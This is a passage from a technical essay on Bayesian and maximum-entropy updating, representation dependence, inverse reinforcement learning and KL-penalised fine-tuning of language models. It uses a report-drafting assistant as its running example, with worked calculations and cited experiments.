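Assumption 3 may be the least realistic for the report assistant, because colleagues don't recite conditional odds regardless of whether they matter. Suppose the colleague's probability for a brief report, p, has the same density as before, but the colleague mentions tables in a thorough report only if p is below 1/2. Otherwise there seems little point. The assistant should now average p over the lower half of its range:

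∫ p × 6p(1 − p) dp / ∫ 6p(1 − p) dp = (5/32)/(1/2) = 5/16, with p running from 0 to 1/2 in both integrals.

A brief report now has a probability of about 0.31. Silence would also have been informative, since it would have raised that probability to 11/16. Other habits lead to other answers:

| When the colleague mentions the 3 to 1 odds | Brief | Thorough, tables | Thorough, no tables |
|---|---|---|---|
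| Always | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| With probability 1 − p | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.150 |
| Only if p is below 1/2 | 0.313 | 0.516 | 0.172 |
| Only if p is below 1/4 | 0.163 | 0.628 | 0.209 |
| Only if p is above 1/2 | 0.688 | 0.234 | 0.078 |

The last row might describe a colleague who expects a brief report and adds the remark about tables as a precaution. The odds between the two kinds of thorough report are 3 to 1 in every row, because the decision to speak depends only on p. The assistant should start on a thorough draft in the middle three rows and a brief one in the last.

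Judy could reason similarly. Grove and Halpern point out that if headquarters could have sent other messages, she might infer that it sent the most important fact first. But the radio failed before the officer finished, so that inference would depend on what order she expected the officer to say things in.

### When the enlarged space is out of reach

One objection is that the agent may not know the protocol. In the prisoners' puzzle, only the number s is unknown, but Judy doesn't know the list of possible messages either. Grünwald and Halpern doubt that she had any such space in mind before she called, or could have known what form it needed to take until she heard the reply. An agent that constructs the space afterwards can easily choose one that supports the answer it already favours. Grove and Halpern also concede that several spaces may seem equally natural but give different answers,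 or that every candidate may seem contrived.

Even when the protocol is known, there may be too many possibilities to list. Grünwald and Halpern imagine a computer that tracks which of 100 people are ill, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possibilities, more than it can list. It could instead store the statements it has heard, but there may be too many statements to remember, and checking whether a possibility fits all of them may be hard. A report with 100 optional features would put the assistant in the same position before it considered the colleague's protocol.

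An agent can instead consider every protocol it can't rule out. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* does this for the Monty Hall puzzle. In the puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which has a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens a different door with no car behind it. If the contestant knows nothing about how the host chooses when neither of the other doors has the car, switching may be strictly better or may make no difference, so the paper finds no strict preference that holds for every protocol.

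In the assistant's example with three hypotheses, the message "thorough" leaves the probability that the colleague wants a thorough draft with tables anywhere between 0 and 1/2, so omitting the tables is never the worse bet. But if the colleague could also have said nothing, that probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the assistant can no longer tell which draft is better.

*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) picks a single answer by assuming that an opponent chose the protocol. This limits the agent's expected loss whatever the real protocol is. Suppose the colleague always sends one of the two messages, and we score the assistant by −ln of the probability it gives to the truth, so lower is better. If the assistant gives 1/3 to thorough with tables after either message, and 2/3 to the other hypothesis still possible, its expected score is 0.637 under every protocol. If it conditions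 on the words, its score is 0.693 under every protocol. The assistant can therefore improve on a literal reading without knowing how the colleague chooses, as long as it knows which messages were possible.

### Modelling why people choose their words

When the protocol is missing, a model from research on language can fill it in. In the Rational Speech Act framework, which *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) extends to time-critical alerts, a speaker weighs how well words will lead a listener to the intended meaning against the effort of saying them. The listener then uses Bayes's theorem to infer the meaning from the speaker's choice of words.

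Suppose the colleague in the example with three hypotheses can also write "thorough, with tables". A literal listener would give the correct hypothesis a probability of 1/2 after either short message and 1 after the long one. Suppose also that the colleague chooses among true messages in proportion to those probabilities, ignoring effort. If the reader wants both features, the colleague writes just "thorough" a quarter of the time. After receiving that message, the assistant should give thorough with tables a probability of (1/4)/(1 + 1/4), or 1/5, down from 1/3 when the longer message wasn't available.

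The result depends on what else the speaker could have said, and in ordinary conversation nobody lists the alternatives. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) addresses this by having models generate them. In one test item, a speaker is asked how Alex's performance was and replies only that Alex sang a song. The expected inference is that the performance was dull. *PragReST* (2026) has a language model compare what a speaker said with what the speaker could have said, and instructs it not to infer more than the context supports. The database assistant in *PleaSQLarify* (2026) also treats a request as a choice among possible wordings, and resolves any remaining ambiguity step by step with the user.

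A written reward function can be evidence in the same way. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) describes inverse reward design, a 2017 method that treats the written function as evidence about what the designer wanted, rather than as a complete statement of it.

### Corrections and lessons

People also choose when to act. Most systems that learn from physical corrections infer only that the corrected movement is better than the original. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, also model the decision to intervene. They used data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put blocks into coloured holes and could step in whenever they liked. They trained a model to predict how likely a person was to intervene at each moment for a given goal, then used Bayes's theorem to treat the time of a correction as evidence about the goal.

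Combining the timing with where the person first grabbed and pushed the arm gave better estimates than either did alone, as long as the researchers excluded corrections in the last tenth of the movement. Once the person had let go, timing added nothing, because people usually released the arm very close to the goal. A follow-up by Wang (2026), *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, found that what happened after an intervention was especially useful for inferring the goal, while what happened before it helped forecast corrections.

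How to interpret a person's behaviour also depends on whether they are trying to teach. *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first released in 2016) models a teacher who chooses demonstrations by how strongly they would lead an observer to infer the right reward function. In two experiments, people who were teaching departed from the most efficient behaviour in the ways the model predicted. A robot that mistook this teaching for ordinary behaviour might conclude that the person preferred the less efficient actions for their own sake.

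In simulations reported in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026), a learner needed about half as many rounds when a teacher chose the comparisons as when it chose its own queries. The teacher knew the true reward and exactly what the learner believed. A learner can expect at most one bit from its own yes-or-no query, whereas a teacher can pick a comparison that rules out three quarters of the remaining possibilities, which is worth two bits.

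But the learner in this system uses only the inequality that each comparison implies and ignores why the teacher picked that pair. The teacher tries to rule out as much as possible while keeping the true reward, so the true reward probably lies near the edge of what remains. A learner that modelled the teacher's choice could use this as further evidence.

### Speakers who leave things out by mistake

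All these inferences go wrong if the speaker didn't choose the words with care. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews evidence that listeners stop drawing the extra inference when they don't believe a speaker had a reason for the wording. An assistant that doesn't believe there was a reason can ask what the speaker meant. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues describe a cooking robot that asks a question only when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption.

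*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models adapt to a speaker in this way. The models built block structures from instructions that sometimes omitted a colour or a number. One speaker omitted only what the models could infer from the previous structure. For the other speaker, that inference was right in only 4 of 12 cases. Feedback after each attempt showed the models what the speaker had meant.

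GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated their confidence 0.6 and 0.28 points lower on a four-point scale when an incomplete instruction came from the unreliable speaker. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its ratings by only 0.1. In a second experiment, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10 and asking a question lost 5, so asking was worthwhile whenever a guess had less than a 75% chance of being right. The best policy was to question the unreliable speaker about every incomplete instruction and the reliable speaker about none.

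| | Questions to reliable speaker | Questions to unreliable speaker | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of these 2025 models came close to that policy. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions, and the other two questioned both speakers almost equally often. Human participants who asked at least one question asked in 37.1% of trials with the unreliable speaker and 27.5% with the reliable one, even though nobody answered their questions.

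## The same die described two ways: does the answer depend on the representation?

So far the assistant has started from a fixed list of possible reports. Someone had to choose that list, and listing the same possibilities differently can change the answer. Critics of the maximum entropy rule call this representation dependence, and it is one of their oldest complaints.

### Six outcomes or fourteen

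Suppose an agent is told that a die has an expected value of 55/14, or about 3.93. If the agent lists six outcomes, one for each upper face, the maximum entropy rule makes each face about 1.16 times as likely as the face with one fewer spot. But the agent could also split the same rolls into fourteen outcomes by recording how the side faces are turned, in more detail for some upper faces than for others. A roll of 1 then counts as one outcome, 2 and 4 as two each, and 3, 5 and 6 as three each.

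| Upper face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six outcomes listed | 0.111 | 0.129 | 0.150 | 0.174 | 0.202 | 0.234 |
| Fourteen outcomes listed | 0.071 | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

Fourteen equally probable outcomes already have an expected value of (1 + 4 + 9 + 8 + 15 + 18)/14 = 55/14, so an agent with the longer list learns nothing from the report. An agent with the shorter list expected 3.5 and has to shift probability towards the high faces. The two agents end up disagreeing about whether a 3 is more likely than a 4.

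Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, doesn't think this is much of a problem for dice, because the cube's symmetry is a reason to list six faces and treat them alike. Preferences rarely have such a symmetry. Suppose the assistant's list has two items, "brief" and "thorough", each with probability 1/2. A developer then lets it produce thorough reports as slides, a PDF or a web page, so the list grows to four items. The maximum entropy rule now gives "brief" a probability of 1/4, although nobody has learned anything about the reader.

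A conditional message can have the same effect. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, give the example that half of all birds fly. If the agent's basic features are "bird" and "flies", maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that something is a bird. If the features are "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three possibilities, and the probability is 2/3. The same happens with the colleague's 3 to 1 message about tables. With four hypotheses, the maximum entropy rule gave a brief report a probability of 0.533. If the assistant doesn't distinguish brief reports with tables from those without, it has three hypotheses and the probability falls to 0.363, so it would start on a thorough draft.

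### A fixed prior removes the problem

To see where the trouble comes from, suppose we split each hypothesis h into kₕ versions. The entropy of the longer list is

H(Q, longer list) = H(Q, original list) + Σ Q(h) H(Q(· | h)).

If no constraint involves the versions, the last term is highest when the versions of each hypothesis are equally probable, and it then equals Σ Q(h) ln kₕ. This weights the probability of each hypothesis by ln kₕ, so the rule favors hypotheses with more versions. With three formats for "thorough", the odds of a thorough report triple, from 1:1 to 3:1.

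Relative entropy splits in the same way as it did for Jeffrey's rule:

D(Q‖P, longer list) = D(Q‖P, original list) + Σ Q(h) D( Q(· | h) ‖ P(· | h) ).

Suppose the constraint concerns only the original hypotheses, and the prior gives each of them the same total probability on both lists. As with Jeffrey's rule, the last term is zero when the versions of each hypothesis keep their old proportions. The agent is then left with the same problem it had before the split, so each original hypothesis gets the same probability as it would have without the split.

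Minimum relative entropy therefore gives the first row of the table if the prior is 1/6 for each face, no matter how finely the agent divides the rolls. It gives the second row if the prior is 1/14 for each of the fourteen outcomes, even if the agent later forgets the side faces. Likewise, the assistant keeps the probability of "brief" at 1/2 if it divides the other half among the three formats.

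Grünwald proves a general version of this result, as do Halpern and Koller. But the result doesn't favour relative entropy over its alternatives. The chi-squared and Hellinger measures are also lowest when the versions stay in proportion, so minimising either one gives the same answer after the split.

The difficulty is now choosing the prior. Maximum entropy in effect starts from a uniform one, and Halpern and Koller show that its answer stays the same under a change of description exactly when the uniform priors on the two lists agree. This happens if the new list splits every hypothesis into the same number of versions. If brief reports also came in three formats, the probability of "brief" would stay at 1/2.

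### Questions the constraint can answer

For an agent with no prior and no symmetry to guide it, Grünwald treats the maximum entropy distribution as a betting strategy rather than a guess at the truth. Suppose a lottery sells a ticket for each listed outcome, all with the same payout. Someone who bets repeatedly and knows only the constraint gets the best worst-case growth rate by dividing their money according to the maximum entropy distribution. Listing the outcomes differently changes the tickets on sale, so it isn't surprising that the best strategy changes too.

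He suggests making the tickets correspond to the values of whatever quantity the constraint mentions. In an earlier example, the colleague told the assistant to expect three pages on average, and the possible reports ran to one, two, three and four pages. The assistant would treat the four page counts as equally probable before applying the constraint. Splitting the four-page report into formats would then make no difference. How far the assistant can trust the result depends on what it wants to know:

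- If printing costs 50 cents plus 10 cents a page, the expected cost is 80 cents. Every distribution with an average of three pages gives this answer, so the assistant isn't guessing.
- The probability that she wants tables is about 0.60. This is a guess, but it doesn't depend on the list, because each page count in the example belongs to a report either with tables or without.
- The page count says nothing about whether she wants slides or a PDF. Grünwald considers any answer to such a question basically arbitrary and would not use maximum entropy for it.

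The proposal keeps irrelevant distinctions from affecting the answer, but it makes the starting point depend on which average the colleague happened to report. If the colleague had reported the average number of tables, the assistant would have started by treating each possible number of tables as equally probable.

### Conditioning needs a starting point too

A Bayesian who conditions in an enlarged space also has to choose a prior. Grove and Halpern kept Judy Benjamin's probability of being in Blue territory at 1/2 with a prior uniform over the probabilities of three of the four areas. They mention that the prior could instead have been uniform over the squares of those probabilities, or over the total probability of Red together with the split inside each territory.

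| Quantities treated as uniform | Blue before the message | Blue after "even odds" | Blue after "3 to 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of three areas | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total for Red, split within Red, split within Blue | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Squares of the probabilities of three areas | 3/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| Probabilities of the two Red areas, each from 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/9 |

In the first two rows, the total for Red is independent of how headquarters divides it, so Blue stays at 1/2. The two priors still describe different beliefs. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the colleague mentions tables only when a brief report has a probability below 1/2. After the message, a brief report has probability 5/16 under the first prior and 1/4 under the second.

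The squares also leave Blue's probability unchanged, but its starting value is wrong. Squaring gives each of the three chosen areas (two Red, one Blue) a probability of 2/7 and the fourth 1/7, whereas the story assumes that all four are equally likely.

The last prior agrees with the story and still lets the message move Blue. Let a and b be the probabilities that headquarters gives to Red Headquarters and Red Second Company. Each is uniform between 0 and 1/2, independently of the other, so each averages 1/4. Write s = a + b for the total. If the odds are 3 to 1, then a = 3s/4, and since a can't exceed 1/2, s can't exceed 2/3. For a given ratio, the density of s is proportional to s, so its average is

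∫ s² ds / ∫ s ds = (8/81)/(2/9) = 4/9, with s running from 0 to 2/3.

That leaves 5/9 for Blue. Even odds allow s to reach 1, so its average is 2/3 and Blue falls to 1/3. This prior is more contrived than the first two, since it assumes that headquarters never gives more than half its probability to one Red area. But it is legitimate, and under it the odds in the message determine whether conditioning raises or lowers Blue's probability.

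### An exact ratio has probability zero

Even with the prior fixed, conditioning on "3 to 1" can give two answers. Headquarters' probabilities vary continuously, so the chance that their ratio is exactly 3 to 1 is zero, and the usual formula would divide by zero. The standard remedy is to allow a small margin and shrink it toward zero. The answer then depends on what the margin applies to, which is known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

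Take Grove and Halpern's own prior, under which a and b have a joint density proportional to 1 − a − b. There are at least two ways to describe the same condition:

1. **The ratio a/(a + b) equals 3/4.** Beliefs within a small margin of this form a thin wedge in the plane with axes a and b. The wedge widens as s grows, so the density of s is proportional to s(1 − s). Its average is 1/2, and Blue gets 1/2.
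2. **The difference a − 3b equals 0.** Beliefs within a small margin of this form a strip of constant width. The density of s is proportional to 1 − s, its average is 1/3, and Blue gets 2/3.

The wedge and the strip both shrink towards the same line, but they contain different mixtures of beliefs however small the margin is. Grove and Halpern choose the ratio because that is what the officer reports. Their choice seems right if the officer would have rounded nearby odds to "3 to 1". If a computer had instead alerted the officer whenever a − 3b came close to zero, Judy should use the strip. The choice depends on the protocol, so Judy needs to know which nearby beliefs would have produced the same message.

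### What a fully independent method can conclude

Halpern and Koller looked for a method that begins with only a set of constraints and avoids representation dependence altogether. They call a change of description faithful if one event implies another in the new description exactly when it did in the old one. A method is representation-independent if it reaches the same conclusions under every faithful change.

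Halpern and Koller prove that if such a method is given only that some event T is true, it yields almost no conclusions beyond those that follow by logic. If T neither implies S nor rules it out, the method can only place the probability of S somewhere between 0 and 1.

A short argument shows why, at least for methods that return a single distribution:

1. The assistant knows nothing about the reader, and its list is "thorough" and "brief". Swapping the two names is a faithful change, so both must have the same probability, 1/2.
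2. On the longer list, translate "thorough" as "slides" and "brief" as "anything else". This is also faithful, so slides must have probability 1/2.
3. The same translation works for the PDF and the web page. The three formats exclude one another, yet their probabilities add up to 3/2.

Halpern and Koller make a similar argument about red, blue and green objects, and doubt that any reasonable definition of representation independence could avoid it. They also prove that a representation-independent method can't assume by default that unrelated features are independent. If nobody has told the assistant how length relates to tables, maximum entropy treats them as independent, and many people who use the rule value this default.

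The first theorem doesn't cover constraints that give probabilities, and some odd rules for handling them are representation independent. One of Halpern and Koller's examples, which nobody would want to use, strengthens "at least 1/4" to "at least 1/3" and otherwise draws only logical conclusions.

They recommend requiring only that the method give the same answers under changes of description that the designer decides are reasonable. To build such a method, the designer starts with priors that match across the reasonable descriptions, then updates each by minimising relative entropy. By the argument about refinement, priors that match at the start still match after every update.

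For example, the assistant could start with every prior under which length and tables are independent. It could then split "thorough" into formats without disturbing this default, but it couldn't replace "tables" with a feature that mixes the two, such as "tables in a thorough report or no tables in a brief one". However, this set includes priors that give "thorough" every possible probability, so the assistant would need some further reason to prefer one draft.

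### Does the list already express knowledge?

One defence of representation dependence is that people choose their categories for a reason. If a publisher's system offers three kinds of thorough report and one kind of brief report, this may be because most readers want thorough ones. The list would then be evidence of what readers want, and an assistant that gave each item the same probability would be using that evidence. Halpern and Koller have some sympathy for this view and compare the choice of language to the biases that every learning system needs in order to generalise.

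Halpern and Koller also give a case against letting the answer depend on the representation. Two agents have different sensors and so describe the world in different terms, but neither has observed anything yet. If their languages alone led them to different conclusions about the distance to a tree, they would each have to change their minds if they swapped sensors. Halpern and Koller conclude that the right position lies between the extremes.

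For the assistant, the defence depends on where the list came from. If a developer added the three formats because the export software supported them, they are no evidence of what readers want. If the formats do reflect demand, the assistant would do better to treat the list as a message and estimate how probable that message would be if readers preferred brief reports. It could then base the list's weight on that estimate rather than on the number of items.

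### Uniform over weights, rewards or policies

The prior matters just as much when an AI learns a reward function from behaviour. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many reward functions may make the same behaviour optimal, so demonstrations alone aren't enough to identify the right one. According to *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a uniform prior is suitable when we know only the range of the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior is suitable when we expect them to be near particular values. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) assumes a uniform prior.

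But a designer can choose what to give a uniform distribution. Suppose the reader never makes mistakes. On Monday she chose a two-page report over a one-page report. On Friday she can choose between two pages and three. An assistant could predict her Friday choice from a weight on the number of pages, from a separate score for each length, or from her policy, here the pair of choices she makes on the two days.

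| What the assistant treats as uniform | Three pages on Friday, before Monday's choice | Three pages on Friday, after it |
|---|---|---|
| One weight on pages, from −1 to 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Independent scores for one, two and three pages | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| The four possible policies | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the assistant models her preference with a single weight on length, her first choice, two pages over one, shows that the weight is positive, so she must always want more pages. If each length has its own score, the same choice suggests that two pages is probably one of her better options. Of the six possible rankings of three lengths, three put two pages above one, and only one of those puts three pages first. With a uniform prior over policies, the assistant learns what she chose in Monday's situation but can't use it to predict what she will choose on Friday.

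Some of this difference comes from what each assistant treats as possible. The assistant that uses a single weight can't represent a reader whose favourite length is two pages. The other two can, but they still disagree with each other.

Another problem arises if a system reports only the most probable reward function. Suppose its posterior for a weight w between 0 and 1 has density 6w(1 − w), which peaks at w = 1/2. The same posterior, expressed in terms of w², has density 3(1 − w), which peaks at w = 0. The two descriptions assign the same probability to every range of weights, but their most probable weights differ. This affects much existing work, since *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* observes that most non-Bayesian methods can be understood as a search for the most probable reward function under some prior.

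Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, compared two ways of setting up the prior. The first puts a prior on reward functions and assumes that people choose actions by the exponential formula. The second puts a prior on policies, updates it on the demonstrations, and then infers reward functions using a prior over how far the person's policy falls short of the best one. They think the second is more natural because it doesn't require a formula for how people make mistakes. However, it still needs a measure over the reward functions that fit a given policy, and the method accepts any measure, so we still have to decide what to treat as uniform.

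Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested both versions on a simple task with a chain of five states. With long demonstrations, the version that started from policies consistently did better than copying the demonstrator, while the version that started from rewards improved slowly as they drew more samples. They attribute this largely to computation. The first version sampled policies that already fitted the demonstrations, while the second sampled reward functions from the prior, few of which fitted. The result is therefore weak evidence about which prior is better.

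Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence that the prior matters. Each demonstration came from a different task with its own reward function. A system that assumed in its prior that all the demonstrations shared one reward function slowly got worse as tasks were added. A system that allowed each task its own reward function, drawn from a common distribution, did better, and its advantage grew with more demonstrations.

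### Counting near-copies

The description also affects how an AI interprets choices, because the exponential formula sums over every option the person had. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, imagine two equally good routes around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The formula gives each a probability of 1/2, but adding two slight variations of the right-hand route lowers the probability of going left to 1/4.

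This changes what a robot learns from someone who goes left. Suppose she either prefers left by 1 or is indifferent. With β = 1 and two routes on the list, her choice favours the first hypothesis by a factor of 1.46. With four routes, the factor is 1.90, even though the extra routes gave her almost no new alternatives.

Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction on people recruited online. In a control group that saw one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group saw three good routes on the right. The exponential formula predicted that 23% of this group would go left, while the researchers' own model, which divides a route's weight by the number of similar routes around it, predicted no change from 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differed significantly from 23% but not from 47.5%. The second group had only 37 people, so the extra routes may still have had a small effect.

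*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that when people disagree, near-copies can also distort the rewards that the standard method learns from comparisons of a language model's answers. The method ranks answers by their average win rate against everything else in the dataset, so adding copies of one answer can change how the others rank. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, are evenly split between A and C, and prefer B to C 65% of the time. A's win rates against the other two add up to 1.10 and B's to 1.05, so A ranks higher. Adding a near-copy of C raises the totals to 1.60 for A and 1.70 for B, so B now ranks higher even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

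Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others. If C and its copy each count for half, A is ahead again. They prove that this makes the learned rewards robust to near-copies. They also tested it on answers to a single prompt, with language models standing in for human annotators. Adding copies changed the standard method's rewards significantly more than the weighted method's.

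Both remedies require a measure of similarity. Bobu and colleagues compare routes by their features, and Procaccia and colleagues suggest comparing answers by the numerical vectors that a language model uses to represent text. A thorough report as slides and the same report as a PDF are near-copies if the measure covers only the words, but different options if it also covers the layout. The developer still has to decide which differences the reader cares about.

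## Entropy in learning from demonstrations and in fine-tuning

When an AI learns by watching someone, the evidence often reduces to averages. A taxi driver's trips, for example, have an average number of left turns and motorway miles, and many different driving habits would produce the same averages. An AI that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from behaviour must therefore choose one of the many distributions that fit the averages, as in Jaynes's die problem.

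### Matching a demonstrator's averages

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each route by a list f of feature totals, such as the miles on each type of road, and assume that a route's reward is a weighted sum θ · f. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had already shown that a learner whose average totals match the demonstrator's earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Many distributions over routes match those averages, so Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy.

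Maximising entropy while matching the averages gives

P(route) = exp(θ · f(route)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of the numerators over all routes, and θ takes the value that makes the averages match. This is exact when actions have predictable results. When chance also affects the outcome, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes it has little influence on behaviour.

Ziebart and colleagues' model gives routes with equal rewards equal probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them start on the same road. Their model gives each route 1/3. A model that applies the exponential formula at each junction gives the two that share a road 1/4 each and the third 1/2, and it can give different figures for the return trip. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a defect. But counting whole routes makes the probabilities sensitive to near-copies. If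 the shared road later split into ten similar lanes instead of two, their model would give a 10/11 probability of starting on it.

They tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 trips they had held back, the model's most probable route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver travelled. The figure was 77.7% for the best junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers took the fastest route.

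### The same weights by maximum likelihood

The formula for routes is also the noisy-choice formula with β = 1. Suppose we start from that formula and look for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. If the demonstrated averages are f̄, the average log likelihood of a demonstration is

ℓ(θ) = θ · f̄ − ln Z(θ).

The slope of ℓ(θ) is f̄ minus the averages the model predicts, so the two sets of averages match at the maximum. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes maximum likelihood with a linear reward as the dual of maximum entropy. The Lagrange multipliers in the entropy problem are the reward weights in the likelihood problem, and the highest entropy equals the negative of the highest ℓ(θ).

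For example, suppose the assistant has seen ten reports that the reader wrote, all between one and four pages long and averaging three. Maximum entropy gives the same distribution as when a colleague said to expect three pages, so each extra page multiplies the probability by 1.521. The reward weight is ln 1.521, or about 0.42 per page, which is also the weight that makes the ten reports most probable. The entropy of the distribution is 1.284, and the average log likelihood of the ten reports is −1.284.

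A developer who accepts the noisy-choice model therefore needs no separate argument for maximum entropy. But the equivalence is not evidence that people choose by the exponential formula, and anyone who doubts the formula has equal reason to doubt the maximum entropy distribution. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee gives no reason to prefer that distribution, since it holds for every distribution with matching averages.

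Both methods also use only the averages from the demonstrations. Even if all ten reports were exactly three pages long, the assistant would assign a probability of 0.42 to the next one being four pages long. To notice that she likes three pages, it would need another feature, such as the square of the page count.

Maximum likelihood also produces a single set of weights, whereas conditioning produces a posterior distribution over them. With a flat prior over the weight, ten reports would leave a probability of about 7% that the reader prefers shorter ones. A thousand reports with the same average would make that probability negligible, but the maximum likelihood weight would be 0.42 in both cases. Ziebart and colleagues mention a result that partly fixes this. If the averages only have to match within a margin, the dual problem becomes finding the most probable weights under a prior that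 favours weights near zero.

Later methods that Yu and colleagues review can replace the weighted sum with a neural network. Maximum likelihood still applies, but without a fixed list of averages to match.

### Fine-tuning with a penalty

Developers who fine-tune a language model already have a reward function and want the model to score well on it. If reward is the only objective, the best model always produces the highest-scoring text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and argues that it would be a problem even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

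The usual remedy is to penalise the model for departing from the reference model, which is the model before fine-tuning. Let P be the reference model's distribution over responses, Q the fine-tuned model's, r the reward and τ the weight of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

J(Q) = Σ Q(y) r(y) − τ D(Q‖P).

To find the best Q, define

Q\*(y) = P(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = τ ln(Q\*(y)/P(y)) + τ ln Z. Substitute this for r(y) in J, and P cancels:

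J(Q) = τ ln Z − τ D(Q‖Q\*).

Only the last term depends on Q, and it is zero when Q = Q\*, so Q\* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially the same proof for agents that take a series of actions.

Q\* is also the distribution that the minimum relative entropy rule recommends when the constraint fixes the average reward at the value Q\* achieves. A distribution with the same average reward but less relative entropy from P would score higher on J, which is impossible because Q\* maximizes J.

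For example, a reference model might give three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the responses might earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Its average reward is then 0.7, and the developers want 1.2. With x = exp(1/τ), the condition that the average equals 1.2 becomes 0.16x² − 0.06x − 0.6 = 0, which gives x ≈ 2.133 and τ ≈ 1.32.

| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
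| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 |
| τ = 5 | 0.429 | 0.315 | 0.256 | 0.83 |
| τ = 1.32 | 0.244 | 0.312 | 0.444 | 1.20 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

Developers usually choose τ first and then measure the average reward. Training may also stop well short of the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using an explicit penalty is often little different from stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the reference.

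### Proportions as constraints

A reward scores one text at a time, but some requests concern a model's output as a whole. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) lets developers state such requests as constraints, for instance that half of all biographies should be about women. The target is the distribution with the lowest relative entropy from the original model among those that meet the constraints.

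If every text must have some feature, the target distribution is the original model's distribution conditioned on that feature. If only a given proportion of texts must have it, the target follows from Jeffrey's rule. Khalifa and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 in which 7.4% of the biographies were about women. To reach 50%, the rule multiplies the probability of each biography of a woman by 0.5/0.074, or about 6.8, and that of every other biography by 0.54. Proportions within each group stay the same, so if few of the women were scientists before, the same small share are afterwards.

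Calculating this target is much easier than training a model to sample from it. After training, about 36% of the biographies were about women. When the team set four targets at once, biographies of scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20% (target 40%), and sports biographies fell from 19.5% to 11.9% (target 10%).

Ordinary penalised fine-tuning also missed its optimum. In a test where every text was supposed to be very positive, 4,418 of 10,000 samples from one such model were the same text, which thanked readers for supporting journalism. This repetition doesn't follow from the formula for Q\*, which multiplies the probability of every text that meets the requirement by the same factor, so no single text should make up so many of the samples.

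In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) developed two more ways to train for proportions. The first converts the constraint into a reward. In the biography example with τ = 1, a bonus of ln(6.8/0.54) (about 2.53) for each biography of a woman would make 50% the optimum. The second penalises both the squared gap between the actual and desired proportions and the relative entropy from the original model.

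They tried both methods on children's stories written by Gemma-2-9B-IT, which made the lawyer a woman in 18% of stories about lawyers. Asking in the prompt for equal numbers of women and men helped but left a substantial imbalance. The second method reduced the imbalance to less than a third of what Khalifa and colleagues' method left, although it moved the model further from the original. Of six professions that the training hadn't covered, four became more balanced and two became less balanced.

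A user might instead state the proportions in a prompt. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%, although it could usually identify the distribution that a prompt described. They then trained it with a reward for outcomes that appeared less often among its other samples than the prompt specified, and the probability of heads fell to 4.1%.

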